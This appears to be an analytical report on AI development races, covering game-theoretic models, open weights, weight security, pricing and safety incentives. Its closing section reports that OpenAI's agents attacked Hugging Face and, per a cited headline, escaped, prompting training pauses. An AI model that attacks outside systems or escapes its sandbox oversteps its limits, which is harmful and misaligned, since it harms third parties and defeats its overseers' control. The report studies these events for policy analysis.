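The safety gained from a month's delay must exceed the right-hand side for the delay to be worthwhile. This is a version of the earlier condition Δp × L > D, with the loss from delay, D, calculated from the number of rivals. If a common rule slowed every developer equally, none would fall behind and the full V would count, so the safety gained would only have to exceed r.

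Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075, and the prize at three times B. With κ at 0.075, a head start of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For three developers π is 0.5, and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. For two, π is 0.6 and the hurdle is 5.0%. For four, π is about 0.43 and the hurdle is 10.6%. A higher hurdle means that developers stop slowing down sooner and put more of their computing power into research:

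| | Hurdle (a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With four or five developers, all of them spend everything except the fixed 5% for safety. Most of the increase in the hurdle between two developers and three comes from the contest, whose part rises from 4.5% to 7.5%. The part from discounting and ignoring the other developers' losses rises only from 0.5% to 0.75%.

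These figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that result. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and only the rows for two and four are predictions. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the refitted hurdle for three developers falls to 1.7% a month. A common rule would then lower the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, the model can't be fitted, because no value of κ makes developers settle on putting half their computing power into research.

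The results are as sensitive to κ as to the number of developers. Halving κ makes three developers cut research to 8%, slightly below the level for two developers in the table. Doubling it drives them to 95%, the same as adding a fourth developer. A restriction that removed one of three developers but made an early lead more valuable would therefore have two opposite effects. According to the formula, a rise in κ of about 72% would return the hurdle for the remaining two to 8.3%.

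### Does each newcomer dilute responsibility?

Gan's main case assumes that, at a given pace, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of developers. Each newcomer then takes over part of that danger, and each developer takes into account a smaller share of the harm its own speed could do. The 2013 model is similar because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. This effect disappears if newcomers add danger of their own.

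Gan also works out the case in which each developer's model carries its own fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total. The hurdle is then about 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so developers would be equally willing to wait in a field of two or five. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, the probability of catastrophe still rises with each additional developer because there are more dangerous models. Having fewer developers could therefore reduce the danger even if none of them became more careful.

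*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals are the worst case. Polborn is also one of the three economists whose 2026 model predicts that more firms mean more danger. In the 2025 model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the least careful player, so the others gain nothing by being stricter, and all of them end up at the same level of restriction.

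Let v be the value of winning compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and a the advantage that the contest gives to a stronger technology. If the risk rises in a straight line as players drop restrictions, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N²/(N−1) × (1 + v/N)/(av)]

With v = 0.1 and a = 30, this gives 42% for two players, 39% for three, 32% for five and 21% for ten. When there are many players, being slightly more reckless is unlikely to change who wins. But a player who does so still faces the full increase in its own risk of destruction, however many others would be destroyed too. A single developer with no rivals would be safer than any of these groups.

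Polborn's result requires that the benefit of winning not exceed the harm from a catastrophe. It also describes only the best equilibrium, because complete recklessness by everyone is always another. And if the contest favours the strongest technology enough, nobody shows restraint, however many players there are. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes that restriction will leave two large, cautious developers. Two rivals need not race, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms can both pause as long as they have not gone far beyond what is safe.

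So the models differ mainly in how much of the danger each developer thinks it is responsible for. If the main danger is that the first company to build a very powerful system loses control of it, the 2013 model fits best, and extra rivals make each company less careful. If any frontier model could cause the catastrophe, even one that comes third, Gan's alternative case seems closer to the truth, and the number of developers affects the total danger more than it affects how careful each developer is.

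### Safety effort and release

Gan's model predicts speed but not how much safety research developers would choose to do. It has to fix safety's share of computing power, at 5%, because the developers' payoff leaves out income from customers. A developer free to choose would move all the computing power that serves its customers into safety, which no company would do. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for every developer, three developers respond by putting all the remaining 75% into capability research. The faster race offsets part of the benefit, so the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The claim that more rivals reduce safety effort, as opposed to delay, rests more on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in whose model firms choose between the two.

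Competition can also make firms delay release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit. Each firm can release its AI at once or test it first, and the tests are imperfect. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but its release shows both firms whether the technology is safe, because their systems are similar.

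At fairly low levels of danger, both firms may release too early for fear of being second. At higher levels, each prefers that the other release first and find out whether the product is safe, so they release less than would be best for their joint profit. At the highest levels, neither releases early, with or without competition. This caution depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe product. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a firm that waits for a rival's open release may learn of a danger too late for anyone to remove it.

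Competition for customers may even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that trains its chatbot better suffers less of this damage and takes sales from the others. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

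Tsoy models only everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers can punish errors they notice, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. More rivals could therefore make chatbots more reliable while making their developers less careful about dangers that would fall on everyone, and fewer rivals could have the opposite effects.

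### Whether a restriction removes any frontier rivals

In Gan's model, each additional developer has its own frontier model and as much computing power as the others. Universities and small firms that depend on published weights have neither, because training costs too much. The *International AI Safety Report* charts the rise in this cost since 2012. Withholding weights from these groups may reduce the number of companies selling AI services, but it doesn't change N, the number of frontier developers in Gan's formula.

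A follower can still put pressure on the leaders if it has some chance of overtaking them. With Gan's κ, a developer six months behind two evenly matched leaders would win the prize about 24% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking, so by this estimate their makers would count as serious rivals. But an American ban on publishing weights would leave them in the race. A follower that can only adapt what the leaders publish is in a weaker position because it cannot start until they have finished.

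Followers may also add little danger themselves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a weak follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The same is true of a stronger follower if the two states are only moderately hostile. A restriction that keeps such a follower from catching up would prevent the risk it might have taken, but it would do so by changing the follower's behaviour rather than the leader's.

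The starting number of developers also matters. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House Accord on AI safety in September 2026, and several Chinese companies compete with them. They are not all equally advanced, but probably more than three are serious contenders. In Gan's main scenario, going from five developers to four changes nothing, because developers race as fast as they can in both cases. The number would have to fall to three before anyone slowed down, and to two before they slowed down much.

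Restricting the spread of weights could reduce the number of frontier rivals if some developer had enough chips and engineers to compete but needed a copy of a leading model to catch up. Examples would be a large cloud company that has fallen behind in research or a state-backed developer with access to stolen weights. Better security against theft might stop such a developer, as might a decision by Moonshot or Z.ai to stop publishing weights. Among companies that can already train a frontier model from scratch, the number that keep competing probably depends more on the supply of chips than on the supply of weights.

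## How copying changes the reward for getting ahead

Restricting the spread of weights can affect how hard frontier developers race, even if the number of developers stays the same, because it changes what the winner gets. A developer that finishes first keeps its advantage only until someone copies the model. Protecting the weights makes that advantage last longer, which raises the stakes of winning or losing and could encourage developers to race.

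### How security raises the stakes

Suppose that two sides are competing to build a very powerful AI. Being the only one to have it is worth 100, and being without it while the other side has it is worth 0. If the weights leak, both sides have it and each gets 50. With q as the chance of a leak, the winner can expect 100(1 − q) + 50q and the loser 50q. The stake, meaning the gain from winning instead of losing, is the difference between the two:

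100(1 − q)

The stake is the winner's expected payoff minus the loser's, so the payoff after a leak cancels out as long as both sides get the same. If the chance of a leak, q, is 0.5, the winner expects 75 and the loser expects 25, which makes the stake 50. If better security cuts q to 0.1, the winner expects 95 and the loser expects 5, and the stake rises to 90.

A higher stake makes teams take fewer precautions in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. When no team knows anyone's capability, these payoffs turn the formula for each team's safety level into

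s = (μ × winner's payoff) / (N × stake)

With five teams and μ = 3, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the safety level from 0.9 to about 0.63. The risk of disaster rises from 10% to about 37%, even though the number of teams and their capabilities stay the same.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that a leak happens at once and that a rival has no other way to catch up. Commey's model of delay allows for both. If a rival gets a comparable model at a random time, at rate λ, and the winner discounts later years at rate ρ, the winner receives this share of what a permanent advantage would be worth:

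ρ / (λ + ρ)

With Commey's figures of 0.95 for λ and 0.35 for ρ, the share is 27%. If theft accounts for 0.30 of the rival's rate, as in the earlier illustration, perfect security raises the share to 35%, which increases the stake by about 30%. By comparison, the stake grows by 80% when q falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The value of q is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a successful spy would have good reason to keep a theft secret. Some developers have promised to protect their weights from criminal groups and disloyal staff, while others have made no public promises.

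The motive to race depends on how likely executives and officials think theft is. Companies have spent enormous sums on models that a capable state could probably steal, so fear of theft can't be discouraging them much, and removing it would add little to their motive. A rival company is also unlikely to use stolen weights, since selling the result would almost certainly invite a lawsuit. The argument that preventing theft strengthens the motive to race is more convincing for states, which can use a stolen model in secret and may care more about military advantage than about sales.

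### When the security arrives

Governments will probably insist on strong security once they regard AI as decisive for military power. If so, the reward for getting ahead will eventually be high whatever companies do now, and the important question is whether the security comes before or after model weights are stolen.

Suppose a company builds, for ordinary commercial reasons, a model that makes AI research several times faster, and a foreign government steals it. The company's own government then imposes strict security on the company. Its next models are safe from theft, so winning is worth nearly the full 100, but the rival can use the stolen model to catch up. The leader has a great deal to lose and only a short lead. Earlier security would have lengthened that lead without changing how much the company had to lose.

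Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader needs six more months at full speed to get from this model to one that far surpasses human researchers. The rival has a quarter of the computing power and would probably need 24 months from the same starting point, but the leader can't rule out eight. After a theft, a leader that plans for the worst case can therefore delay by up to two months without falling behind. If the rival instead had to build the model itself first, and this took a year, that leader could delay by up to 14 months. A leader that relied on its best guess of 24 months could delay by up to 18 months even after a theft, because the rival has less computing power. Early security is therefore most valuable to a leader that plans for the worst case.

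Security also has a drawback here, because it limits espionage, which shows each side how far the other has got. A government that can't see into a rival's laboratories may fear that it is behind and speed up, and the rival may then notice and speed up too. Knowing the size of each other's nuclear arsenals can calm two states in the same way. Unlike counting warheads, though, stealing a model also gives the thief a tool for building the next one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that knowing a rival's progress can also make a race more dangerous when the rivals turn out to be close together.

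A developer could let a rival use its model through an online service, which would show what the model can do without handing over a copy. But the developer could hold back its strongest model or offer a deliberately weakened version. The rival would need proof that the service was running the strongest model at full capability, and it would be hard to design a proof that revealed nothing else.

### What copying does to those who are behind

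The stake calculation assumes a fixed set of competitors, but copying can add new ones. A government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up may decide not to compete and instead spend its money on defending itself against other countries' AI. If someone then publishes a model close to the frontier, the government's researchers can learn from it, and the race may look winnable.

If a developer published strong model weights, another company could train its own model more easily, but customers would pay less for that model because they could use the published one. A government that wants military or political power cares much less about lost sales. Publishing strong weights may therefore weaken the race between companies while strengthening the race between states.

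People who fall behind may also become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate reward and moved a player forward faster, but they raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Being behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development.

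If governments and companies behave in the same way, a restriction that holds a rival several months back may make that rival more reckless, and a leak that let it catch up would make it less so. The leader should respond differently, since in the 2013 model a wide lead makes the leading team more careful. The experiment also left out the most dangerous feature of AI races, which is that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Participants might have been more cautious if their risks could have ruined both players, or they might have cared less about a danger that the other player could cause anyway.

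### If every developer published its findings

Gan analyzes the case where copying is complete and immediate. Developers in his race normally keep their discoveries private, but here he supposes that they all publish every capability finding immediately, so they reach each level of capability together.

No developer can get ahead under this arrangement. Each of the N developers has a 1/N chance of winning the commercial prize however hard it works, so the prize no longer gives any of them a reason to go faster.

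Sharing also makes each developer take full account of the danger it adds. In the ordinary race, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger. When three developers share a frontier, the same extra work brings their common arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the ratio of benefit to danger is the same for one developer as for the whole industry. The hurdle for a month's delay is then the same as under a common rule, and developers slow to the pace they would choose jointly. The probability of catastrophe falls to 6%, as under that rule. If the prize stopped rewarding speed but developers kept separate frontiers, the probability would fall only to 12%.

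Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- They come with a lag, during which the publisher has a head start. With his figures, a developer four months ahead of two level rivals would win the prize about 40% of the time instead of 33%, so even a short delay brings back some of the reward for speed.
- Developers keep some of their research private, and that research can still put them ahead.
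- Published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If American developers shared findings only among themselves, they would need some way of keeping them from everyone else.

Gan's result is also about findings, while an open-weight release provides a finished model. A rival can run and adapt that model, but it doesn't automatically learn how to train a better one. Moonshot and Z.ai can therefore publish weights and still compete over the next model. The result only weakly supports publishing weights, though it shows that copying can in principle calm a race as effectively as a strict speed limit.

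Partial copying can also help if it makes the prize smaller. When Gan cuts the prize in his main scenario by two thirds, three developers reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to about 8%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than he gets by removing one of the three developers. When he triples the prize, they race at full speed and the probability rises to 81%. It is unclear how much copying would shrink a real prize, since the winner might still have the best-known product and the most customers.

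### Monopoly profit and the promise to share

Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that copying discourages research because a firm that can't stop others from using its ideas earns little from them. In their view, innovation therefore requires some monopoly profit. Bostrom applied this argument to AI in 2016, writing that a rule that discouraged trade secrets or patents might reduce spending on research and slow AI progress.

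Bostrom also listed motives for research that don't depend on monopoly profit. A company does research partly so that it can understand and use what others discover. Copying takes time, so the originator is the only one using the idea for a while. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a new way to extract ore from its own deposits. Researchers want to publish to show how good they are, which gives employers a reason to let them. Openness also saves effort, because companies no longer duplicate each other's work or negotiate over patents. He therefore thought that a general rule in favour of openness could either speed AI up or slow it down. A single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed it up, because its choice would weaken other companies' motives less than a general rule would.

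The companies that publish weights today have these remaining motives. Alibaba and Google sell cloud computing and many other products, and Nvidia sells the chips on which models run. Free models can increase demand for these products, so copying barely reduces the companies' reason to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI earn much of their money by selling access to their own models, so they would lose more from copying.

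Bostrom saw a further benefit in committing to openness. The more developers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if someone else builds it first, the less reason they have to put speed before safety, and the more easily they can cooperate. If openness becomes an established norm, or if developers make promises they can't easily withdraw, they may expect later, more powerful systems to be shared too.

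Firms can share the benefits without publishing weights. Under the windfall clause, they would pledge part of any enormous profit, which would reduce the stake in the same way while keeping the model secure. This would also avoid the main danger that Bostrom saw in openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be close to the frontier and the leader may be unable to pause without losing its place. A leak also narrows the leader's advantage, and it gives the loser a copy of the model but no claim on the winner's profits or say in how the winner uses its own copy.

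Rivals who don't believe a company's promise to share would race anyway, and they would have reason to doubt it, because a company that had just built the most powerful AI in the world would be in a good position to break its word. Published weights are at least proof of sharing, because the publisher can't take them back.

### Price pressure from open models

A developer's commercial reward for getting ahead is what customers will pay, and a good free alternative limits that. Suppose a closed model is worth $50 a month to a customer and a free open model is worth $30. The developer can charge at most $20. If it builds a better model, worth $70, it can charge $40. The improvement earns it an extra $20, the same as it would have without the open model. An open model whose quality stays the same therefore reduces the developer's income without reducing its reward for improving.

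The open model may be improving too. If it is about to be worth $55, the old closed model will earn nothing and the new one will earn $15, so the reward for improving falls from $20 to $15. A company that cares only about profit then has slightly less reason to race. But open competition could hurry a company that would have been content to earn its $20 and take its time, because without a better model it will have no income.

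*Open weights are quietly closing up*, an essay on the market for models, compares open weights to generic medicines. Once a generic version of a treatment exists, drug companies charge less for the original and concentrate on new, more advanced treatments. Hosting companies generally offer open models for less than a tenth of the frontier price per token, and the threat that customers will switch holds frontier prices down even if few of them do. The essay warned that this pressure on prices was weakening, partly because Meta had not published the weights of its newest models. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* of his newsletter that Meta has since published the weights of a large one, Muse Spark Open.

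Prices show some of this pressure. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives these prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Open | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 3.00 | 15.00 |
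| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 10.00 | 50.00 |

DeepSeek R1 cost less than a twentieth as much as its nearest closed-weight competitor. Kimi K3's price was much closer to that of frontier models, and it used more tokens than most models to answer the same questions. Running a standard set of tests with K3 cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Closed developers have cut prices most on their cheaper models. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that at the old price Luna would have compared worse than DeepSeek's V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Anthropic launched its stronger model Opus 5 on 24 July, just over a week after K3's launch, at $5 and $25, the same price as Opus 4.8.

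Business customers also credit open models with keeping their costs down, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. But lower prices need not mean lower income for developers. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that the price war may hurt profit margins but is increasing demand. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models easily, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, by Taboga's estimate, even though their use grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch, because many buy through long contracts or subscriptions instead.

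Investors seem to have expected K3, the new open model, to hurt its closest imitators most. Between 15 and 17 July, around its release, shares in Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, fell by 35% and those of MiniMax by 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5% and those linked to Anthropic by 2%. Taboga attributes the difference to factors other than the model itself: established products, computing capacity, contracts that customers trust, and the difficulty of switching suppliers. He doesn't treat the falls as proof, because companies also reported earnings and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed during the same days.

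### Does cheaper AI leave less for safety?

Advocates of restriction can argue that price pressure reduces the profits that would have paid for safety work. It may also slow or speed up the race, depending on which profits it reduces. In Gan's formula, the hurdle for delay depends on the size of the prize relative to what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If open models halve the prize, the hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month, and they slow down. If open models instead halve what each developer keeps either way, the hurdle rises to about 10.8%, and all three race at full speed because the prize is now a larger share of what they can hope to earn.

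The price cuts and share prices fit the more worrying possibility better. Open models seem to have done the most damage to models a little behind the frontier, while the best closed models kept their higher prices. A developer in that market has a strong reason to stay ahead. But the evidence covers only a few months, and growth in use may have made every leading developer's ordinary business more valuable despite lower prices.

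In Tsoy's model, competition makes businesses spend more on the safety of their chatbots. The developer that supplies the language model may still invest too little in safety, because its safety training helps all the businesses but it has to bargain with each of them over fees.

Each business adds safety training until its model has as much as the business wants. Suppose that this is 100 units. If the developer has already provided the equivalent of 60, the business adds 40. If the developer has provided 150, the business adds nothing and gets a safer model than it would have paid for. The final level is the higher of what the business wants and what the developer provides.

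Open weights give the businesses an alternative. If they only use it to bargain for lower fees, the developer earns less but invests as much in safety as before, because its best level of investment depends on how much an extra unit of training earns, which the alternative doesn't change. If the businesses switch to the open model, they lose the developer's training and have to do their own. In the example, safety then falls from 150 units to 100 if the developer had been generous, and otherwise stays at 100.

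The reassuring part of this result assumes that the developer can pay for any investment that will earn back its cost. A developer that is short of cash may cut safety work anyway, especially on dangers that no customer has noticed. The discouraging part assumes that the open model's publisher does only the minimum safety training. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, which suggests that some publishers do more. Tsoy's result also covers only everyday errors, so price competition might still take money from research on loss of control.

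### What decides the direction

For a leader considering another month of testing, the expected loss from waiting is roughly the chance that the delay will lose it the lead, multiplied by the stake. Security against theft raises the stake and may lower the chance. In the example at the start of this section, the stake is 50 with weak security, so if a month's delay has a 20% chance of losing the lead, the expected loss is 10. With strong security the stake is 90, so the leader becomes more willing to wait only if security cuts the chance by more than 44%, to below about 11%. A smaller cut leaves the leader less willing to wait than it was with weak security.

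How security affects the leader's incentive to race depends mainly on how the rival would catch up. A state with plenty of chips but weak research might depend almost entirely on stolen weights. Good security would then remove most of the danger of waiting, and the leader could slow down even though it had more to lose. If two states can each build the most powerful systems unaided, theft mainly limits how long the winner stays ahead, so preventing it raises the stakes but hardly lowers the chance of being overtaken. Security probably changes little between two American companies, since neither expects to use the other's stolen weights.

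Once a rival has stolen a model that speeds up research, securing the next one raises the reward for getting ahead but can't restore the lost lead. A believable agreement to share the benefits could lower that reward at any point, even with perfect security.

The race between American and Chinese developers lies between these cases. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai make most of their progress through their own research and distillation, better protection of American weights would increase the reward for getting ahead more than it would make waiting safer. But if they would rely mainly on stolen weights or research tools to keep up once AI does most of the research, securing the weights before then would give an American leader more time.

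## What developers can do, and have done, with a protected lead

Extra time makes a model safer only if its developer spends that time on safety. Advocates of restriction often assume it will, and until recently there was little evidence from developers' behavior to test that assumption. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models, Anthropic said it had no need to do so, and the heads of both companies called for the industry to slow down.

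### Two uses for a lead

Bostrom feared that a close race would take away the leader's option to pause. That option matters most if some of the safety work can't start until the system exists, because the right method of control depends on how the system works. He imagined a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A team eight months ahead can do that work and still come first, but a team one month ahead would probably lose its place, and any influence over what happens next, to a developer that skips the work.

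He also argued that a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or that its makers might have to leave out some abilities. A developer that accepts such a handicap in a close race falls behind, but one with a large lead can accept it until researchers find a way to make the system safe with less loss of performance. If they never find one, Bostrom hoped the leader could use the remaining time to arrange a worldwide agreement against building the faster, more dangerous kind.

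Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a use of the lead that doesn't require anyone to stop development. The essay puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier. If the closed models were safe and the open ones that followed were not, people could use the closed models during those six months to prepare for the danger. But the essay concedes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the closed models may not be safe either. A six-month lead is also exactly as long as the safety work in Bostrom's example, which leaves no room for delay.

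### Security and the margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tied this argument to security in Situational Awareness (2024). He thought an American lead of one to two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but a lead of one to two months would leave none, because both countries would rush through the most dangerous period. He expected the margin to vanish almost at once if China stole a model that could do AI research by itself.

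Security that could stop a determined state takes years to build. A company that reaches dangerous capability without it can continue and risk having its results stolen, or pause to build the defences and risk losing its lead. If it pauses, months that might have gone into alignment go into security instead. The two partly overlap, since barriers that keep thieves away from a model can also stop a misbehaving model from getting out.

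Aschenbrenner worried even more about stolen research ideas than about stolen weights. He estimated that the ideas would be worth at least as much to China as ten times more computing power. Guarding the weights alone would therefore protect only part of the lead.

Aschenbrenner's explanation of why companies neglect security raises a doubt about the rest of his argument. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted it. The same is true of a slowdown for safety testing. Even if the United States is two years ahead of China, a leading American developer that is only two months ahead of the next one could lose its position during a long pause. American companies could use the national lead for safety only if they all slowed down, by agreement or because the government made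 them. Aschenbrenner expected that only something close to a government project could keep the weights from China. Such a project would end the competition between companies, but the government would then have to choose how much speed to give up for safety.

### Why a leader might not use the time

A protected lead reduces what a developer loses by being cautious, but it doesn't increase the developer's gains from caution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a finished model and a guaranteed six-month lead. The first month of testing reduces its expected losses by $200 million, the second by $120 million, the third by $70 million, and later months by less. Each month of delay costs $100 million in lost sales. The company tests for two months and then releases the model, leaving four months of its lead unused.

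If better security had stretched the lead to a year, the company would still have tested for two months. With no lead, and a delay costing $250 million a month, it would not have tested for even one. So only the first part of the lead changed its behaviour. The company would test for longer only if it stood to lose more from a failure, for example because a court or a customer would punish it, or if a rule required the tests. Otherwise, it will probably spend the spare months on its next model.

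Bostrom's argument is stronger for a developer that wants to avoid disaster for its own sake. He feared that a careful team would have to give up the lead to a careless one, but he did not argue that having a lead would make a careless team careful.

### When fear of disaster is enough

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and may become more likely as the firm goes further above. A disaster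 permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would harm a firm as much as the danger it would face if both firms started at the threshold and raced forever.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't keep to the threshold permanently.
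- Between that value and (1 − g)α, endless racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing instead of keeping to the threshold. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up if it keeps to the threshold while its rival races.

With invented values of 0.6 for α, 0.2 for β and 0.5 for g, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 82% and lowers its rival's by about 18%. The cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.3 a year, which correspond to annual chances of disaster of about 18% and 26%. These firms would therefore knowingly accept an annual chance of disaster of up to about 18% before restraint became possible. If safety research went faster, so that g was 0.75, both cutoffs would fall by half and the firms could hold back at lower levels of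 danger.

Weight security can instead raise the cutoffs. If it lets a firm keep more of the profit from a better model, so that α rises to 0.7 while β stays the same, the cutoffs rise to 0.25 and 0.35.

The leading firm has to give up its lead to slow down. In the restrained equilibrium, it waits near the threshold until the follower catches up, and then both keep to the threshold. It accepts this because it expects the follower to slow down too. If it expects the follower to race forever, waiting may leave it worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for such a rival earns 1.5% less than one that races from the start. A leader also has to use its lead early, because once it is far above the threshold, it races on even against a rival that would cooperate. The wait would be long, and the danger would continue throughout it.

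The threshold in this model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader can't use its lead to do the safety research Bostrom had in mind. The firms in the model also know how dangerous their technology is, while real executives have to guess, and the one who guesses the danger is lowest has the most reason to race. On the other hand, the model's firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Executives who also care about other people would hold back sooner.

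### Secrecy protects a lead and weakens trust

Restraint of this kind depends on each firm noticing when the other stops holding back. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model and its rival finds out. During that delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead of L × (1 − g). When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, restraint survives only if L is below a certain limit.

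With the invented values above and later profits discounted at a rate of 0.5 a year, a constant hazard of 0.21 gives a limit of about four months, and a hazard of 0.25 gives about 26 months. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can hold back no matter how long the delay is.

Keeping a model in-house protects its weights best but hides its abilities from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an independent evaluator work inside each company and report on the company's progress. Rivals would then learn about a new model before its release without getting a copy.

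States have the same difficulty in a sharper form. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, through war, loss of control or a seizure of power at home, that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, but their argument needs this order.)

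If the other state is holding back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. So inspections wouldn't have to be perfect, as Katzke and Futerman point out. But the result depends heavily on how bad racing is. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other was holding back. If a government thought it could control a superintelligence and valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever it believed about the other side.

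Even imperfect inspections can reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not enough to learn how to defeat it. An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped training might also learn its methods or find a way to access its weights.

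Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check a state's superintelligence project without seeing its other military work, because the project would need the very largest data centres and could run separately from the military's other computers. They admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Their argument fits a state project better than a company. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models to sell them, so an inspector would struggle to examine the dangerous research without seeing the ordinary business too.

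### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and the company prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to its new, more secure systems.

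OpenAI attributed the training pause to the break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classed as critical. It reached that view of Astra on 7 August, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the pause to late July. The break-in therefore probably triggered the pause, and Astra was probably a reason for staying cautious afterwards.

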